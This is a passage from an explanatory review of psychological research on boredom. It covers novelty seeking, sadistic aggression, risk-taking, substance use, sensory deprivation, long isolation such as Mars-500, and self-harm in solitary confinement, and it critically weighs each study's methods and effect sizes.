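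In the first experiment, students who chose the unpleasant pictures may only have wanted something new, because these were the only real change on offer. The second experiment therefore made both options new. Of 150 participants, some looked at repeated neutral pictures for about 12 minutes, while others saw them briefly or not at all. Everyone then chose between a new neutral set and a new unpleasant set. The bored participants chose the unpleasant set more often, and their stated wish for novelty helped explain the difference. But they had no pleasant set to choose, so they may have picked pictures of cockroaches only because these were less dull than new pictures of leaves and light bulbs.

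The third experiment did offer something pleasant. The researchers showed 145 people either pleasant or unpleasant pictures until they were moderately bored. The participants then chose among four new sets: a more pleasant one, a more unpleasant one, a neutral one and one similar to what they had just seen. Over 70 per cent chose a set that differed from what they had seen, but people choosing at random would have done so 75 per cent of the time, because three of the four sets differed.

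People bored by pleasant pictures, such as skydivers and desserts, often chose unpleasant ones, while people bored by unpleasant pictures tended to choose pleasant ones. In Texas A&M University's *Feeling bored?*, Lench sums this up as "we want change, even if that change is unpleasant."

If she is right, boredom is dangerous mainly for people who are comfortable. Someone tired of pleasant things might try unpleasant ones, but danger can also become tiresome and should then leave a person wanting peace and quiet, so people would swing back and forth rather than climb steadily toward extremes. However, each person in these experiments made only one choice, so nobody knows whether they would have swung back. The researchers also did not check whether the new pictures relieved the boredom.

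### Cruelty and the other options

A shock or an ugly picture affects only the person who chooses it. Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, asked whether boredom also makes people harm others. In the last four of their nine studies, which had 4,097 participants in total, they made some people bored and gave them a chance to be cruel.

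Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, describes one of these experiments. The researchers took away the phones of 129 people and put each person in a cubicle for 20 minutes with either a film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. The cubicle also held a modified coffee grinder and three cups, each with a maggot and a name on it. Participants could shred the maggots if they wanted to. (The grinder did not actually harm them, but the participants did not know this.)

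Thirteen people put at least one maggot through the grinder, and 12 of them were watching the waterfall. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 18 per cent of the bored people and 2 per cent of the others. Boredom made a large difference, but about four in five bored people left the maggots alone. This is also the clearest case in these experiments of an action that people had reason to think was irreversible, unlike a shock, which stops when the person stops pressing.

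In later experiments, people watched a boring or interesting video online and could change how much money another participant would receive. When they could either add or take away money, boredom increased taking only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty. When they could only take money away, boredom increased taking among everyone, including the lowest scorers. Pfattheicher and colleagues found that a wish for excitement and novelty helped explain the cruelty.

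The same video and the same temptation affected ordinary people differently depending on whether they could do something kind instead, which is the strongest evidence that alternatives matter. The kind option did not need to be especially exciting, since it too only changed a stranger's pay.

However, these bored participants could only amuse themselves in ways that affected other people. Some may have just wanted to click on something, without wishing to hurt anyone. Müller-Boysen, Pirla and Pfattheicher (2025) tested this in *On the relation between boredom and social behavior* by adding a harmless pastime. They published their plan before collecting the data, so they could not change their predictions to suit the results.

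The 3,568 participants each received 50 pence and watched a five-minute video of either two magicians performing tricks or a stone. After two minutes, they could click on pictures, and each click cost them 10 pence. Clicking on one picture raised a stranger's pay, clicking on another lowered it, and clicking on a picture of animals affected no one else. Participants could also keep their money. Some had all three pictures, while others had the animals and one of the other two.

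On average, people who watched the stone were more than 1.5 standard deviations more bored than people who watched the magicians. But boredom had no significant effect on what participants did, as the average numbers of clicks show.

| Pictures available | All clicks, stone | All clicks, magicians | Harmful clicks, stone | Harmful clicks, magicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and animals | 1.53 | 1.58 | none possible | none possible |
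| Harmful and animals | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| All three | 1.74 | 1.54 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Among people who could not help the stranger, those who were bored made an average of 0.03 more harmful clicks than those who were not. Among people who had all three pictures, the bored ones made slightly fewer. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

Müller-Boysen and colleagues offer several reasons why their results differ from earlier ones. Clicking cost money, and people who take online surveys for pay may care more about 50 pence than about a few dull minutes. Participants also never saw the effect of their clicks, and they knew the video would end soon, whereas studies that found self-harm or sadism often bored people for 15 minutes to an hour. The experiment had enough participants to detect effects as large as the earlier ones, but the price of 10 pence a click may have made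 the effect too small to detect.

Cost therefore looks like the most interesting difference. In most of the other experiments, the harmful option had little or no downside beyond being unpleasant. If a charge of 10 pence is enough to cancel the effect of boredom, the urge must be fairly weak, at least over five minutes. But the researchers did not run a free version for comparison, so they can't say how much of the difference was due to the price.

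It is also unclear whose behaviour the alternatives change. The earlier experiments found that a cruel personality mattered when people had the option to be kind. The newer one measured a broader trait, the tendency to pursue one's own advantage even at other people's expense. In the planned analysis, boredom affected people high in this trait no differently from others. When the researchers put back the participants they had excluded, for instance for admitting that they had been distracted, boredom increased harmful clicks among people high in the trait, but only when there was no option to be kind. This is the reverse of the earlier pattern, so it would be unwise to use either result to predict who will turn cruel.

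### What a better option changes

Boredom can make ordinary people more willing to hurt themselves or others when their only alternative is to do nothing, although many still decline. Having a better option reduces this effect. When people also had a kind option, boredom led only those who already enjoyed cruelty to take more money from strangers. In the one experiment with both a harmless pastime and a price on every click, any harm boredom added was too small to detect.

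However, a better option does not always remove the harm. The earlier example of the game and the climb assumed an agent that always takes the most valuable option left. Such an agent would have played only the birdsong until it grew so stale that the pig sound was better. The students instead divided their plays between the two sounds, even in the neutral group, just as people in the shock experiments tried every button.

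For a bored agent that samples in this way, a good alternative makes bad choices less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. This is a minor problem when the worst choice is four seconds of a screaming pig. But if each play had a 1 per cent chance of doing something irreversible, the neutral students, with about 11 plays each, would have a 10 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. The bored students, with about 30 plays each, would have a 26 per cent chance, even though they liked the dangerous option no better.

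## Boredom, sensation seeking and real-world risk-taking

The shock and picture experiments kept people bored for about an hour at most and gave them few options. Researchers who study gambling, drinking, drug use and dangerous driving have to rely on surveys and diaries, which mostly measure boredom proneness rather than temporary boredom.

### Two overlapping questionnaires

Many recent studies measure boredom proneness with the Short Boredom Proneness Scale. People rate eight statements, including "I find it hard to entertain myself," from 1 to 7.

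The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman developed a questionnaire to measure sensation seeking, which he defined as seeking varied, novel, complex and intense experiences and being willing to take physical, social, legal and financial risks for them. The 40-item version has four subscales, which cover thrill and adventure seeking, experience seeking, disinhibition (a readiness to break social norms) and boredom susceptibility (intolerance of routine and repetition) (de-Juan-Ripoll, Chicchi Giglioli and colleagues, 2021, *Why Do We Take Risks?*).

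A person's sensation-seeking score therefore partly measures how they react to boredom, which can make its correlation with boredom proneness misleading. Suppose the four subscales vary equally and independently, so that each correlates 0.5 with the total. If boredom proneness correlates 0.4 with boredom susceptibility and not at all with the other three, it will correlate 0.2 with the total. A researcher who saw only the total might conclude that boredom-prone people like thrills, when the correlation arises only because both questionnaires include questions about boredom.

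The boredom scale has the opposite problem, because its last statement is "Unless I am doing something exciting, even dangerous, I feel half-dead and dull." Bieleke and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data to see which statements grouped together. In 44 per cent of the samples, this one grouped with statements about harmful ways of dealing with boredom rather than with the rest of its scale. Boredom susceptibility is also hard to measure. Among de-Juan-Ripoll's 98 participants, the subscale had a reliability of 0.53, below the 0.70 researchers usually want.

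Boredom-prone people tend to score higher on sensation seeking, but their taste for thrills seems modest. Kılıç, van Tilburg and Igou (2020), in *Risk-Taking Increases Under Boredom*, asked 180 Americans how likely they were to take various risks. Boredom proneness correlated only 0.15 with recreational risks, such as whitewater rafting. The correlation was 0.28 for financial risks, 0.33 for health and safety risks, and 0.50 for ethical risks, such as revealing a friend's secret. If boredom proneness were mainly an appetite for excitement, it should have correlated more strongly with recreational risks than with ethical ones.

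People who do dangerous sports aren't especially prone to boredom either. Wolff, Bieleke and Keller (2022) surveyed 936 athletes in *Boredom Proneness Predicts Self-Assessed Decision Errors in Sports*. On a seven-point scale of boredom proneness, snowboarders averaged 2.15, climbers 2.84 and competitive video game players 3.29. Perhaps snowboarding keeps people from getting bored, or perhaps boredom-prone people give it up before they get good at it. In all the sports, the more boredom-prone athletes rated themselves as less skilled.

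### Gambling, driving, drink and drugs

People with a gambling problem score higher on boredom proneness than people who don't gamble, according to *The development of the Metacognitions About Boredom Scale (MABS)*. But the results depend on which questionnaire researchers use. The systematic review *Connected by Boredom* describes a study of online poker players in which boredom proneness predicted gambling addiction, and another study, by Mercer and Eastwood, in which only boredom susceptibility did. Mercer and Eastwood think people gamble because they are under-stimulated, which susceptibility measures, rather than because they feel bad, which proneness measures. However, susceptibility is part of a sensation-seeking scale, so their result might reflect a liking for risk.

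Students' drug use shows a similar split. *Associations Between Trait Boredom and Frequency of Cannabis, Alcohol, and Tobacco Use* (2023) surveyed 414 students and found that boredom susceptibility predicted whether they used cannabis and alcohol yearly, monthly and weekly, while boredom proneness predicted only monthly drinking.

Bieleke and colleagues asked 636 adults how often they did various things, and found that fast and reckless driving went together with other risky behaviour. People who scored one standard deviation higher on boredom proneness scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on this group of behaviours. That association is large for a personality questionnaire, but it leaves 77 per cent of the variation in risky behaviour unexplained. It also relies on people's own reports of both their boredom and their driving, given in one sitting.

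*Boredom in a Time of Uncertainty* found that, during the pandemic, people who had recently been more bored also reported more use of alcohol, marijuana and other drugs, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.42. The correlations with reported increases in use were smaller, at 0.18 to 0.21.

Many people blame boredom for their own behaviour. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) to Explore the Associations Between Boredom and Alcohol Use* (Baumgardner, 2025) cites a British study in which 61 per cent of young drinkers said they had drunk to relieve boredom in the past year. In 2018, a Russian man stole an armoured vehicle from a driving school, destroyed a car with it and crashed into a liquor store, then told reporters he was "just bored". But people remember past feelings poorly, and may find boredom easier to admit than other reasons.

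A survey that questions each person once can't show whether boredom leads to drinking, heavy drinking makes ordinary evenings seem dull, or some third factor causes both. It also can't show whether a person drinks more when they are more bored than usual, which is the comparison needed to judge whether fading interest pushes an agent toward risk.

### Following the same people over time

Baumgardner describes a study in which Weybright and colleagues questioned high-school students in Cape Town every six months for two to three years. When students were more bored in their free time than was normal for them, they also reported more use of alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. The link was stronger among students who were generally prone to boredom. However, the students reported their boredom and drug use at the same time, so either could have come first, and they may not have remembered the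 previous six months accurately.

Baumgardner's own study used much shorter gaps. For 14 days, 160 students who drank at risky levels answered questions on an app about their mood, how meaningful their current situation seemed, and their drinking. They were prompted four times a day, about three and a half hours apart. When students were more bored than usual, they were slightly less likely to be drinking at the next prompt, and if they did drink, they didn't drink more. Students who were more bored on average across the 14 days didn't drink more either.

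This is the most direct test of whether boredom leads to drinking within hours, and its result contradicts the common view. The result may partly reflect students' timetables, since lectures are more boring than parties. The participants also already drank a lot, so alcohol was not new to them. Kuerbis and colleagues, whose work Baumgardner also describes, studied problem drinkers who wanted to cut down. Those aged 50 or over drank more on days when they were more bored, but younger ones did not.

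Broader evidence also weakens the idea that people usually drink to escape an unpleasant feeling. In meta-analyses of people's moods and drinking within the same day, Tovmasyan and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to drink when they were in a good mood, but not when they were in a bad one. Studies of this kind have rarely looked at boredom separately, so the finding isn't conclusive.

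Gambling may also become boring. Kılıç and colleagues mention a 30-day diary study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which people gave boredom as a main reason both for starting to gamble online and for eventually stopping. Boredom thus led people to start a risky activity, and satiation later led them to stop. This fits the hope that a drive that can be satisfied will stop pushing agents toward drastic novelty, but stopping did not recover the money people had already lost.

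### Breaking pandemic rules

The pandemic let researchers study boredom when most of the usual ways to relieve it were unavailable. Drody, Hicks and Danckert (2022), in *Boredom Proneness and Rule-Breaking*, surveyed 376 people in Canada and the United States in the summer of 2021. Age explained about 2 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking, and boredom proneness explained a further 23 per cent. Adding self-control to the analysis explained no further variation.

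However, their measure of rule-breaking combined only four questions, about hours spent at home, social visits, shopping in person and having guests. A person who often went to the supermarket would score higher even if they broke no rules. The measure may partly reflect how much people went out, and people who hate being bored presumably go out more.

In *Pandemic Boredom* (2023), Westgate, Buttrick and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 63,336 people in 116 countries and found little evidence that boredom from lockdowns affected risky health behaviour. They were interested in boredom caused by the lockdowns rather than in who was easily bored, which was Drody's question. The two results are compatible if boredom-prone people bend rules more than others but a spell of boredom does not turn careful people into rule-breakers. Baumgardner's findings fit this too, at least in that moments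 of boredom did not lead students to drink.

### Experiments on risky choices

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by offering people gambles. In their second study, Kılıç and colleagues gave 108 people 24 choices between a guaranteed sum of hypothetical money and a 50 per cent chance of twice as much, so the average payout was the same either way. Participants rated their boredom at each choice, and the odds of choosing the gamble rose by 9 per cent for every extra point on the seven-point scale. In the third study, 229 people chose between wheels to spin for a chance to win real money, and the odds rose by 7 per cent per point.

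These small factors compound across the scale. If someone gambles 40 per cent of the time when not at all bored, a factor of 1.09 implies they would gamble 53 per cent of the time when as bored as possible. A factor of 1.07 implies 50 per cent.

But the researchers measured how bored people were during a repetitive task and did not assign anyone to be bored. The more bored people may also have been more tired or less attentive, or may have liked gambling more to begin with.

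Bench, Bera and Cox (2020) made people bored with a video of two men hanging up laundry. In an account published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that bored people worried less about common causes of death and guessed that fewer people died of them. Bored people also thought activities such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet were less likely to hurt them and more likely to benefit them.

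In the final study, people inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned more points, but if the balloon burst, the player lost that balloon's points. Bored people pumped more and burst more balloons. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations, about ten times the average effect of emotions on risk-taking in a recent meta-analysis.

Pirla and Navarro-Martinez (2022), in *Does boredom affect economic risk preferences?*, then ran four experiments with 1,384 people and found no effect. In the first three, people chose how much of a dollar or a pound to keep and how much to put into a lottery with an even chance of returning two and a half times the investment or nothing. The money was real in the first two experiments and hypothetical in the third. The comparison groups watched a nature documentary or, in the second experiment, copied out only one reference.

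| Experiment | Boring task | Invested by bored group | Invested by comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (190 people) | Spotting repeated digits | 50.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |
| Second (522 people) | Copying out five references | 62.9 per cent | 64.9 per cent |
| Third (418 people) | Watching a man drone on about office supplies | 61.1 per cent | 64.2 per cent |
| Third, another group | Copying out references | 63.2 per cent | 64.2 per cent |

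All the bored groups invested slightly less than the comparison groups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. More importantly, Pirla and Navarro-Martinez could rule out an increase of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists call a small effect. In the second experiment, an increase of that size would have been about 6 cents of the dollar.

In the fourth experiment, 254 students each made 40 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Bored students chose the riskier one about 50 per cent of the time, and the others 49 per cent. The researchers could rule out an effect of 0.35 standard deviations but not a smaller one.

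These results are stronger evidence than the earlier ones about simple bets, because the samples were larger and the researchers randomly assigned people to be bored. In the last two experiments, the boring tasks raised boredom by more than a standard deviation. But the stakes were tiny, and people were bored for only about five minutes. Pirla and Navarro-Martinez point out that choices in money gambles predict risky behaviour outside the laboratory poorly. In one study they cite, such choices did not predict smoking or heavy drinking.

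### Risk, novelty and plain carelessness

A gamble may be risky without being novel. In Pirla and Navarro-Martinez's lottery, people knew the odds and prizes beforehand, so playing it would teach them nothing and hardly be exciting. In the balloon game, nobody tells players when balloons tend to burst, so they have to pump to find out. Players who pump more could therefore be curious about the balloons rather than fond of risk.

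Yakobi and Danckert (2020), in *Risk Taking and Impulsivity in Boredom*, suggest something similar. They had 62 students choose how many times to pump each of 100 balloons, which burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps. A player who chooses n pumps banks n points if the balloon survives, so the average score is

n × (128 − n) / 128

Pumping a balloon 64 times earns the most, an average of 32 points, compared with 27.5 for 40 pumps and about 30.5 for 50. Most students were too cautious. Boredom-prone students pumped more and earned more money (boredom proneness and earnings correlated at 0.31), and their risk-taking was a sensible way to learn about the balloons. Students who felt more bored at the time decided faster but did not take more risks.

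However, this result may not be reliable. Pirla and Navarro-Martinez describe four later studies by Yakobi and Danckert, with over 1,300 people, in which boredom proneness did not predict risk-taking in the balloon game or in two other tasks. Boredom-prone people were instead more likely to switch between options at random.

Random choices can look like a taste for risk. If a careful person normally picks the risky option 30 per cent of the time, but boredom makes them stop paying attention and choose at random on half the rounds, they will pick it 40 per cent of the time (half of 30 plus half of 50), even though they like risk no more than before. Someone who normally gambles 70 per cent of the time would drop to 60 per cent and seem to have become more cautious. Most people prefer the safe option when the average winnings are equal, so inattention will usually make them seem more willing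 to take risks than they are.

Wolff and colleagues' findings on athletes support this explanation. Boredom proneness was unrelated to the athletes' general willingness to take risks and to how much they pumped in the balloon game (an association of 0.02). But boredom-prone athletes more often regretted both taking risks in their sport and being too passive. Erratic decisions would lead to both kinds of regret, whereas people who simply love risk should rarely regret holding back.

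The explanation may not cover everything, because boredom proneness was still weakly linked to risks in the athletes' own sport. Boredom-prone athletes were somewhat more likely to think that others would call their style risky (an association of 0.12). Boredom-prone climbers and snowboarders also needed slightly less certainty before they would skip a hold or try a new trick that might injure them.

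It also does not clearly apply to temporary boredom. In their fourth experiment, Pirla and Navarro-Martinez found that bored students chose no more erratically than other students. Boredom-prone people may choose carelessly whether or not they are bored at the moment.

In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people repeatedly chose between two options that came with more or less varied sights or sounds. They came to avoid the more monotonous option, and the more bored they said they were, the more they avoided it. Their choices were best predicted by the entropy of what they had experienced, which measures how unpredictable a sequence is. A tone that never changes has zero entropy, while four tones in random order have 2 bits. These people found variety without taking a risk, so a bored agent that can get variety safely may not need to take risks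 either.

### Poor self-control

Poor self-control could make people both easily bored and reckless. People who struggle to stick with tasks and resist temptation will often find the tasks boring and take more risks. Bieleke and colleagues cite studies in which boredom proneness and self-control had correlations between −0.61 and −0.74, so the questionnaires for these two traits measure much the same thing.

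An overlap this large could explain most of the survey results. If boredom proneness correlates −0.67 with self-control, and self-control correlates −0.5 with risky behaviour, then boredom proneness will correlate about 0.34 with risky behaviour even if boredom has no effect on it. That is close to the 0.32 that Kılıç and colleagues found across all kinds of risk.

Drody's pandemic survey is the main evidence against this explanation, because boredom proneness still predicted rule-breaking after the researchers took self-control into account. But when two questionnaires overlap so heavily, researchers can easily attribute to one an effect that belongs to both. They also added boredom proneness to their analysis first, so the 23 per cent attributed to it includes any effect it shares with self-control.

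Boredom might also temporarily weaken self-control. In Kılıç's third study, people with good self-control took fewer risks than others when they were not bored, but this difference shrank as boredom rose. A lack of excitement, attention or meaning did not explain why bored people took more risks. If boredom does weaken self-control, having good self-control would protect people least when they most wanted something new. The study did not manipulate boredom, though, so this is only a possibility.

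Bieleke and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to measure the urge to escape boredom separately from the tendency to be bored. It includes statements such as "I'll do anything to avoid feeling bored." The urge correlated weakly with boredom proneness (0.18). People with a stronger urge were slightly more likely to respond to boredom in useful ways (0.20) and in harmful ways (0.21). Boredom-prone people, by contrast, reported fewer useful responses (−0.36) and many more harmful ones (0.59).

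This fits theories in which boredom pushes people to do something else but doesn't determine what they do. A strong wish to escape boredom seems to make people more active in general, and something else about boredom-prone people, quite possibly poor self-control, makes the activity harmful. When the researchers also accounted for harmful responses, the association between boredom proneness and risky behaviour fell from 0.48 to 0.23.

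### An effect in a few people

Boredom could also make a few people much more reckless without affecting anyone else. Suppose it raises risk-taking by one standard deviation in one person in ten and doesn't change it in the other nine. The average then rises by 0.1 standard deviations, half the effect that Pirla and Navarro-Martinez ruled out, so their experiments would almost certainly have missed it.

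Some studies find stronger effects in particular groups. Among Baumgardner's students, those with higher average boredom drank more if they also found their lives less meaningful than others did. In Cape Town, the boredom-prone students responded most to changes in boredom. In the shock experiments, people with a history of self-injury took the most shocks. But these are three different groups, and researchers who divide their participants in enough ways will eventually find a group that stands out by chance. Nobody has identified the reckless minority in advance and shown that boredom affects them and not the rest.

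## What sensory deprivation and long isolation do to people

In the experiments described so far, bored people nearly always had something to press, eat or choose. Sensory deprivation experiments took almost everything away, so they show what happens to a person's desire for novelty when very little is available. The desire might fade from lack of use, or it might grow like hunger until the person would accept something drastic.

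### Three days in a cubicle

In the early 1950s, Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal paid male students $20 a day to do nothing. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published the first results in 1954. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes the set-up, which Doane reused with small changes. Each student lay on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle where the light was always on. A translucent mask let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited what he could feel with his hands, and the hum of fans covered other sounds. He could sit up to eat, and he could quit at any time.

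Doane lists how long 18 of the 29 men in the earlier studies stayed. Their stays ranged from 30 to 135 hours and averaged 75, or just over three days. These 18 were the men who could say when their hallucinations began, so the other 11 may have stayed for less time. Doane's own volunteers agreed to between three and six days, and he turned away anyone who doubted they could stand it. Even so, two of the nine men whose times he gives came out in under three days.

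The students became eager for things they would normally have ignored. The experimenters played some of them recordings, including a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol and an old stock-market report, and the students kept asking to hear them again. This fits the theory that boredom depends on the alternatives. The students would ordinarily have had friends, books and films to choose over a stock-market report, but in the cubicle they had little besides the hum of the fans.

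The students asked for the same dull recording of a stock-market report, which suggests that people with far too little stimulation lower their standards before they demand anything stronger. But nobody offered them anything exciting or dangerous, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred it.

*The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) also reports impaired thinking, childish emotional responses and hallucinations during isolation. Nine of the 13 men in Doane's main group saw things that were not there, from streaks of light to wallpaper patterns and whole landscapes. These hallucinations may not have been a response to boredom, because going without patterned vision seems to be enough to cause them, even in people who have plenty to do. Doane also had four men wear the mask while they talked, listened to the radio and walked about, and two of them hallucinated, one of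 whom began to do so while out for a walk.

### Working for flashes of light

Jones, Wilkinson and Braden measured the appetite for novelty more directly in *Information Deprivation as a Motivational Variable* (1961). They kept students in a dark, quiet room and let them press a button to see sequences of coloured lights, some predictable and others partly or wholly random.

Bits measure how unpredictable a sequence of lights is, just as they do for tones. If nine in ten lights are red and the rest are green, in random order, each flash carries about 0.47 bits on average. If the two colours are equally likely, each flash carries 1 bit. A sequence that alternates between red and green changes with every flash, but it carries 0 bits once the viewer has spotted the pattern.

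The students worked harder for the less predictable sequences, and their demand for lights rose the longer they spent in the dark. Jones concluded that a lack of information acts as a drive, much as a lack of food does.

Jones's results differ from those of Geana's experiment, in which people preferred a series of numbers they could learn from over a random one. His students worked hardest for a random sequence of lights, which offers almost nothing to learn. Perhaps deprivation makes people less particular, as it did with the stock-market report. Geana's participants also had a learnable alternative.

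In *The Homeostatic Character of Information Drive in Humans* (1967), Jones and McGill argued that people regulate how much information they take in, so that they want less after they have had plenty, just as hunger falls after a meal. This drive can be satisfied, but it returns. Suppose a person isolated in a room can watch sequences of coloured lights. If their appetite for information grows by 6 units an hour and each sequence reduces it by 2, they need three sequences an hour to keep it from growing. If the lights become familiar and each sequence reduces it by only 1 unit, they need six. The person is never permanently satisfied, but they also don't need anything more extreme than coloured lights.

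It is harder to say whether demand eventually levels off. Jones's sessions were short compared with a winter at a polar base or a long prison sentence, so demand that rose over the first hours in the dark might not keep rising for months.

### The panic button

The volunteers' expectations may have caused some of the effects seen in these experiments. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe tested this by keeping the trappings of a deprivation experiment but removing the deprivation. *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes how they put people in a well-lit room for four hours with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and optional sums.

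Before ten of these people went in, the experimenters screened them for physical and emotional disorders, repeatedly assured them that the experiment was safe, and had them sign a form releasing the researchers from legal liability. They also showed them a red "panic button" that would get them out at once. Other people spent four hours in the same conditions without these preparations and were told they were only a comparison group. Afterwards, the two groups showed statistically significant differences on tests for the effects of sensory deprivation, and these differences resembled the ones that earlier studies had attributed to deprivation itself.

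Orne calls such cues "demand characteristics". He thinks volunteers want an experiment to succeed, so they look for signs of what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. He does not claim that real deprivation has no effects, and four hours in a pleasant room would not be enough to show that. But his criticism applies to the McGill work, where Doane told his volunteers to report any "visual images" they had.

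Expectation is unlikely to explain everything Doane saw. When he put five hallucinating men in complete darkness, their images became more vivid for a few minutes, then disappeared within two hours in three of the men. Volunteers would have had trouble guessing that they were supposed to react this way. Jones's results may be easier to explain by expectation, because a student with one button and nothing else to do could easily guess that the experimenter wanted them to press it. But that doesn't explain as well why they would press more for random lights.

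### People who find the dark restful

Other people enjoy having very little to see or hear. The psychologist Peter Suedfeld used dark, quiet rooms as a treatment and found that a day in one could help smokers cut down. Many of the people he and his colleagues studied found the experience calming. They also replaced the alarming name "sensory deprivation" with "restricted environmental stimulation". By 1991, researchers widely regarded restricted stimulation as beneficial, according to *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* by Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill.

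The rooms were dark and silent, which is easier to sleep through than the constant light and humming fan of the McGill cubicle. People who come for treatment also expect it to help, and their one-day stay was shorter than the three to six days Doane asked for. In a US Army report, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and Smith describe experiments in which people spent four days in a dark, quiet cubicle. They conclude that the effects depend on many conditions besides the isolation itself.

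These calm people are a problem for any theory in which a lack of novelty must produce a growing urge for it. As with the risky climb, the outcome depends heavily on the value of resting. People's expectations of an empty room seem to change that value, so the same room can make one person restless and another content.

### Months with the same few people

Mars-500, which ended in November 2011, is probably the longest simulated space mission with published, detailed behavioural records. Six men lived for 520 days in a sealed 550-cubic-metre facility in Moscow. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) describes how they did maintenance, exercised, took part in scientific experiments and dealt with simulated emergencies. Halfway through, three of them walked on an imitation Martian surface.

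Sensors on the men's wrists recorded every minute of movement. Their activity fell steeply at first and then declined slowly for most of the mission. According to Popular Science's *Mars500 Crew Became Lazy And Sleepy During Moscow-Based Fake Space Mission*, the steep fall lasted about three months. In the last 20 days, when the men knew they were about to get out, they slept less and moved much more, although they had no extra work to do.

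The men may have moved less partly because they had less to do. On a 100-point scale, their average workload rating fell from 43 in the first quarter of the mission to 30 in the third. They don't seem to have been worn out, since their ratings of physical exhaustion also fell, from 23 in the first quarter to 18 in the last. The late burst of activity also suggests they could have been more active all along. Their long quiet spell fits the opportunity-cost theory of boredom, because they had nothing better to do for most of the 520 days.

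The six men differed more than the averages show. Basner and colleagues found that one man reported some symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, while two others showed no distress or disturbed behaviour. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another, and two men accounted for 85 per cent of all the conflicts. Some of the men may have argued with mission control because isolation made them want excitement and they had few other ways to get it, but they may just as well have had real grievances.

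These findings suggest that isolated people become passive, but they don't show that isolated people avoid risk. Basner and colleagues measured mood, conflict, sleep, movement and alertness, but not risk-taking, and a sealed facility in Moscow offers few chances to do anything reckless. The space agencies had also chosen healthy volunteers, who could quit whenever they wanted.

Crews who spend the winter in Antarctica face real danger, and they too seem to become less active in some ways. In *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (2018), Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith followed 27 people during about ten months at Concordia, a French-Italian station on the polar plateau. Around midwinter, the crews reported making less effort to solve problems, avoid them or distract themselves. The researchers suggest that people may cope with the stress by entering a kind of mental hibernation. Monotony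 is only one possible cause, because Concordia is also dark for months and its altitude makes the air thin.

Shorter confinement may affect people very little. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, a paper on a newer Chinese simulation, describes a 105-day trial run for Mars-500 in which the crew's sleep, stress hormones and reported stress did not change. If the crew of the longer mission was similar, their steep drop in activity over the first three months may have been a fairly comfortable adjustment rather than a sign of distress.

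The McGill students asked for recordings within days, while the Mars-500 crew became less active over months. The crew had work, conversation and exercise throughout, so this difference does not necessarily mean that the students' appetite for stimulation grew while the crew's faded. A person may live quietly for a long time with modest stimulation and still become desperate without any.

### Solitary confinement

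Prisoners in solitary confinement typically spend 23 hours a day in a cell. They have fewer comforts than a Mars-500 crew and, unlike the McGill students, cannot leave. Many harm themselves. Having nothing new to do may drive them to something this drastic, but so may loneliness, coercion, or the illnesses that some had before they entered solitary confinement.

*Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014), the largest study of the subject, covers 244,699 stays in New York City's jails. Inmates harmed themselves during 1,303 of these stays, or 0.5 per cent. Only 7.3 per cent of stays included any solitary confinement, but those stays accounted for 53.3 per cent of all acts of self-harm. After the researchers adjusted for age, serious mental illness, length of stay and ethnicity, the odds of self-harm were 6.9 times as high among inmates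 who spent time in solitary.

The paper's text and table disagree about when the risk was highest. In the text, the risk is 2.1 times the normal rate on days in solitary and 6.6 times on the same inmates' days elsewhere in the jail. The table has these figures the other way round, and it is almost certainly right. If the text were correct, solitary confinement would have held about a fifth of the jail population on an average day, and the inmates who went there would have spent about 177 days in it. The table implies about 6 per cent of the population and 51 days.

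By the table's figures, there would be about 10 first acts of self-harm among 1,000 inmates held in solitary for 30 days, compared with between one and two among 1,000 inmates who never went to solitary.

Yet monotony can't be the whole explanation. Among inmates who spent time in solitary, 373 of the 695 first acts of self-harm happened while they were elsewhere in the jail, and first acts were most frequent shortly before they entered solitary. Kaba and colleagues explain that inmates often waited days or weeks for their punishment to begin, and that staff might move those who harmed themselves to a treatment unit instead. Many inmates told the medical staff they would do anything to escape solitary, and some set fire to their cells.

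These inmates harmed themselves to get out of solitary rather than to find novelty. Some of these acts broke further rules and led to more time there. This is a kind of escalation, but it comes from trying to escape an unbearable place, which a person might do even with no appetite for novelty.

### Illness, punishment and loneliness

Prior mental illness explains some of the self-harm, but probably not much of the difference in self-harm between inmates who went to solitary and those who didn't. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) combined five studies of 27,455 inmates. Inmates with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of being sent to solitary as a punishment, and those with a severe disorder had 1.31 times the odds.

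That difference is too small to produce the New York result. Serious mental illness affected 4 per cent of jail stays there and made self-harm about eight times as likely. If serious mental illness were 1.3 times as common among inmates in solitary, their average rate of self-harm would be only about 7 per cent higher. Kaba and colleagues also found a strong link between solitary and self-harm among adults with no serious mental illness. However, they had no data on which rules inmates had broken or whether inmates had harmed themselves before. Impulsive people may both break more rules and hurt themselves more often, whether or not they are in solitary.

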